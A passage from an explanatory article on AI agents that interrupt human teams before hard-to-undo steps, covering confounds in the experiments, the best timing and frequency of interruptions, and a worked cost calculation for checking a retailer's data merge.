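Several things besides the conversation could explain the lower scores. All the talk-first pairs worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans and gave longer ones higher scores, and the talk-first pairs wrote 454 words on average, compared with 740 for the others. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The missing documents are a smaller problem, since the gap is still at least 3.3 points under the worst assumptions about which pairs dropped out.

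Many pairs also couldn't follow the protocol. Of the 62 pairs that handed in a plan and described how they had worked, 23 never managed to meet. Their plans averaged 12.3 points, almost the same as the 12.5 for the 22 pairs that met and used Copilot together as instructed. So something other than talking first may have lowered the scores, such as failed calls or lost time, which could have affected both groups. The comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not control which pairs met.

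Even with these problems, the result deserves weight. It comes from employees at a real company, the effect is large, and losing a quarter of the documents is serious whatever the cause. The grading didn't measure whether talking first helped anyone catch an error, so better scrutiny could in theory have made up for some of that loss. Farach and colleagues expect such protocols to work better when partners know different things, the technology is reliable, and the task requires them to combine their knowledge. Córdova and colleagues' hiring task met all three conditions, which may be part of why a lighter intervention succeeded there.

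### When to interrupt, how often, and who pays

The best time to interrupt is shortly before a step that is hard to undo, when people can still check the work. For the retailer, that means before the file goes to the printer. An agent that interrupts when people agree quickly might have caught the bad merge, which an agent that waits for disagreement would probably have missed. But people also agree quickly when the work is sound, so this trigger will cause many needless interruptions unless the company reserves it for decisions with serious consequences. The prompt should also name something specific to check, because "Are you sure?" would probably have sent the analysts back to the row total.

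None of these experiments varied how often an agent interrupts while counting the errors people caught, so the right frequency is unknown. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could bring a collaboration to a halt. They suggest allowing an intervention only when the task seems at risk, or limiting the agent to one every so many messages. A company can also estimate what each interruption costs. Suppose a question about the matching rule takes each analyst three minutes, or $2.50 at $50 an hour, and leads to the discovery of a bad merge 30% of the time. With $1,200 at stake, asking both analysts is worthwhile if more than 1.4% of merges are faulty:

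(2 × $2.50) ÷ (.30 × $1,200) ≈ 1.4%

The figure rises to about 14% when 20 people in a channel stop to read and think about the same question. Sending the question to one named person would take much less of people's time and leave less doubt about who should check. Participants in Córdova and colleagues' study preferred messages that everyone could see, but private ones worked just as well. One compromise would be to post the question in the channel and address it to one analyst.

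Each interruption takes the analysts' time and attention, while the retailer and its customers get most of the benefit. The retailer should therefore treat the checking as part of the job and allow time for it. If the mailing is still due at the same hour, the easiest way for the analysts to make up the time is to dismiss the question without looking at the rows.
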